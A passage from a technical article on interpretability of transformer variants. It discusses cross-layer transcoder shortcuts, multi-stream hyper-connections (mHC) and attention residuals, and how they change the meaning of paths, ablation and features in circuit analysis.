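The longer account of the study also reports signs of shortcuts in real models. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, the two tools gave different explanations of how the model predicts the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. The cross-layer graph suggested pure memorisation, while the per-layer graph also included general features for lists of present-tense verbs.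 Steering against these features changed the prediction to "selling". It had a similar effect on an invented licence, which suggests that the features are real and not specific to the memorised text.

The hand-built network proves that a cross-layer transcoder can skip a real step and that its training can reward doing so. But the network has only 16 possible inputs, and a lookup table may be much harder to build for ordinary text. The Gemma evidence is less conclusive because nobody knows the true steps, and the researchers accept that the per-layer transcoder might have invented some. They suggest penalising each layer's output vector separately, but a reader who had tried this on Qwen 3 models reported little change in the distribution of active features across layers. Preliminary evidence from Li and Subramani suggests that switching to features may not make circuits more specific to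 their tasks either.

### Several streams instead of one

Features still assume that there is a stream in which to find them. Hyper-connections, which the DeepSeek-V4 models use in a constrained form, keep several. With n streams as the rows of a table X, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, give an update rule that we can write as

X′ = RX + pᵀf(qX).

Here q holds the weights for the block's input, p holds those for its output, and R mixes the streams. The model computes these weights partly from the current input. An ordinary residual block is the case with one stream and all weights equal to 1.

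When R was unrestricted, repeated mixing amplified signals by a factor of up to 3,000 in a model with 27 billion weights, and training became unstable. Xie and colleagues therefore require the entries of R to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1, so mixing preserves the total. For example, if two streams hold 6 and 2 and exchange a tenth of their contents, they end up with 5.6 and 2.4, which still add up to 8.

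A block's write is now n vectors, all multiples of the same output. Every later R redistributes them, so to find how much of a write reaches a given block, we have to follow it through every mixing step in between. Ablation also becomes ambiguous, because we can either set f to zero and keep the mixing or pass all the streams on unchanged, and the results may differ.

If a path records only whether the signal goes through or past each block, there are still two choices per block. If it also records the stream, each choice has n possible destinations, one per stream. With four streams, each block multiplies the number of paths by 8 instead of 2. Two blocks therefore give 4 × 8² = 256 paths, counting all four starting streams, compared with four in an ordinary network.

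Many of these paths may carry very little. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) finds that a typical attention or MLP block in DeepSeek-V4-Flash effectively uses about two of the four streams. Mixing happens mostly in early layers, and the streams remain largely separate from layer 22 to layer 42. A write there mostly stays in the streams it entered, so the idea of a running sum works fairly well again.

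The streams themselves are another possible unit, though most interpretability methods assume a single stream, as Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note in *Ablate and Rescue*. They trained a four-stream model with 781 million weights, zeroed two streams at one layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the change in the model's predictions this undid. For streams 0 and 2, restoring either one undid most of the change (81 and 75 per cent), so the two are largely redundant. Streams 1 and 3 had similar contents, but restoring stream 3 undid 82 per cent of the change and restoring stream 1 only 67 per cent, so similarity was a poor guide to importance, as it is with layers.

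In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the dominant stream changes from layer to layer, so we can't assume that a stream plays the same role throughout the model. Training might give each stream a fixed role, and *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) assigns different training objectives to different streams with a similar aim.

### A weighted average instead of a sum

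The team behind the Kimi models designed attention residuals to stop each write's share of the stream from shrinking with depth, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) restates their rule. Let v₀ be the embedding and vᵢ the write of block i. Block l receives

hₗ = Σᵢ αₗᵢvᵢ, with αₗᵢ = exp(qₗ · norm(vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(qₗ · norm(vⱼ)),

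where both sums run over the embedding and all earlier blocks. The block then writes vₗ = fₗ(hₗ). The vector qₗ is fixed after training, but the weights still vary from token to token because the writes do.

A write is now easier to identify than in a shared sum, but it no longer has one size for the whole network, since one later block may give it a weight of 0.6 and another 0.01. Ablation again needs a more exact definition, because zeroing a write and removing it have different effects. Suppose the embedding and two writes all score 0, so each has a weight of 1/3. If we replace one write with zeros, all three weights stay at 1/3. If we remove it from the list, the other two rise to 1/2.

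The number of paths is still 2ⁿ, but every step along a path now has a weight. If there are three blocks, and each block and the output weight the embedding and all earlier writes equally, the direct path from the embedding has a weight of 1/4 and the path through all three blocks has a weight of 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/24. Unlike a residual network, this network has no path that is guaranteed to bypass the blocks at full strength. The weights also depend on the writes, so changing what one block writes can alter paths that don't go through it.

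Variants of the design change the natural unit further. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* sums the writes within each group of layers, so later groups can adjust the weight of a whole group but not of a single block within it. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) computes several independent sets of weights, so a write has several weights even for one later block. Researchers don't yet seem to have published causal tests of attention residuals like those for hyper-connections.

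### What remains usable

Blocks remain useful as places to intervene. In all these designs, a block still turns one input vector into one output vector, which we can record, remove or replace if we specify what happens to the mixing weights. Testing a feature also requires choosing where to change it. The features of a cross-layer transcoder contribute to several layers, so Ameisen and colleagues had to choose a range of layers. They usually picked the range with the largest effect, which makes the test easier to pass.

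Features describe what the vectors contain better, and paths can then link one feature to another. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Paths in the graph run from features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote their first letters, to the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" in the original model, features that promote an acronym starting with "DA" also weakened, as the researchers had expected from the graph.

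Such paths explain less when the main step is choosing where to attend. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features at option B, but it treated the attention patterns as fixed, so it couldn't show how the model had picked that option.
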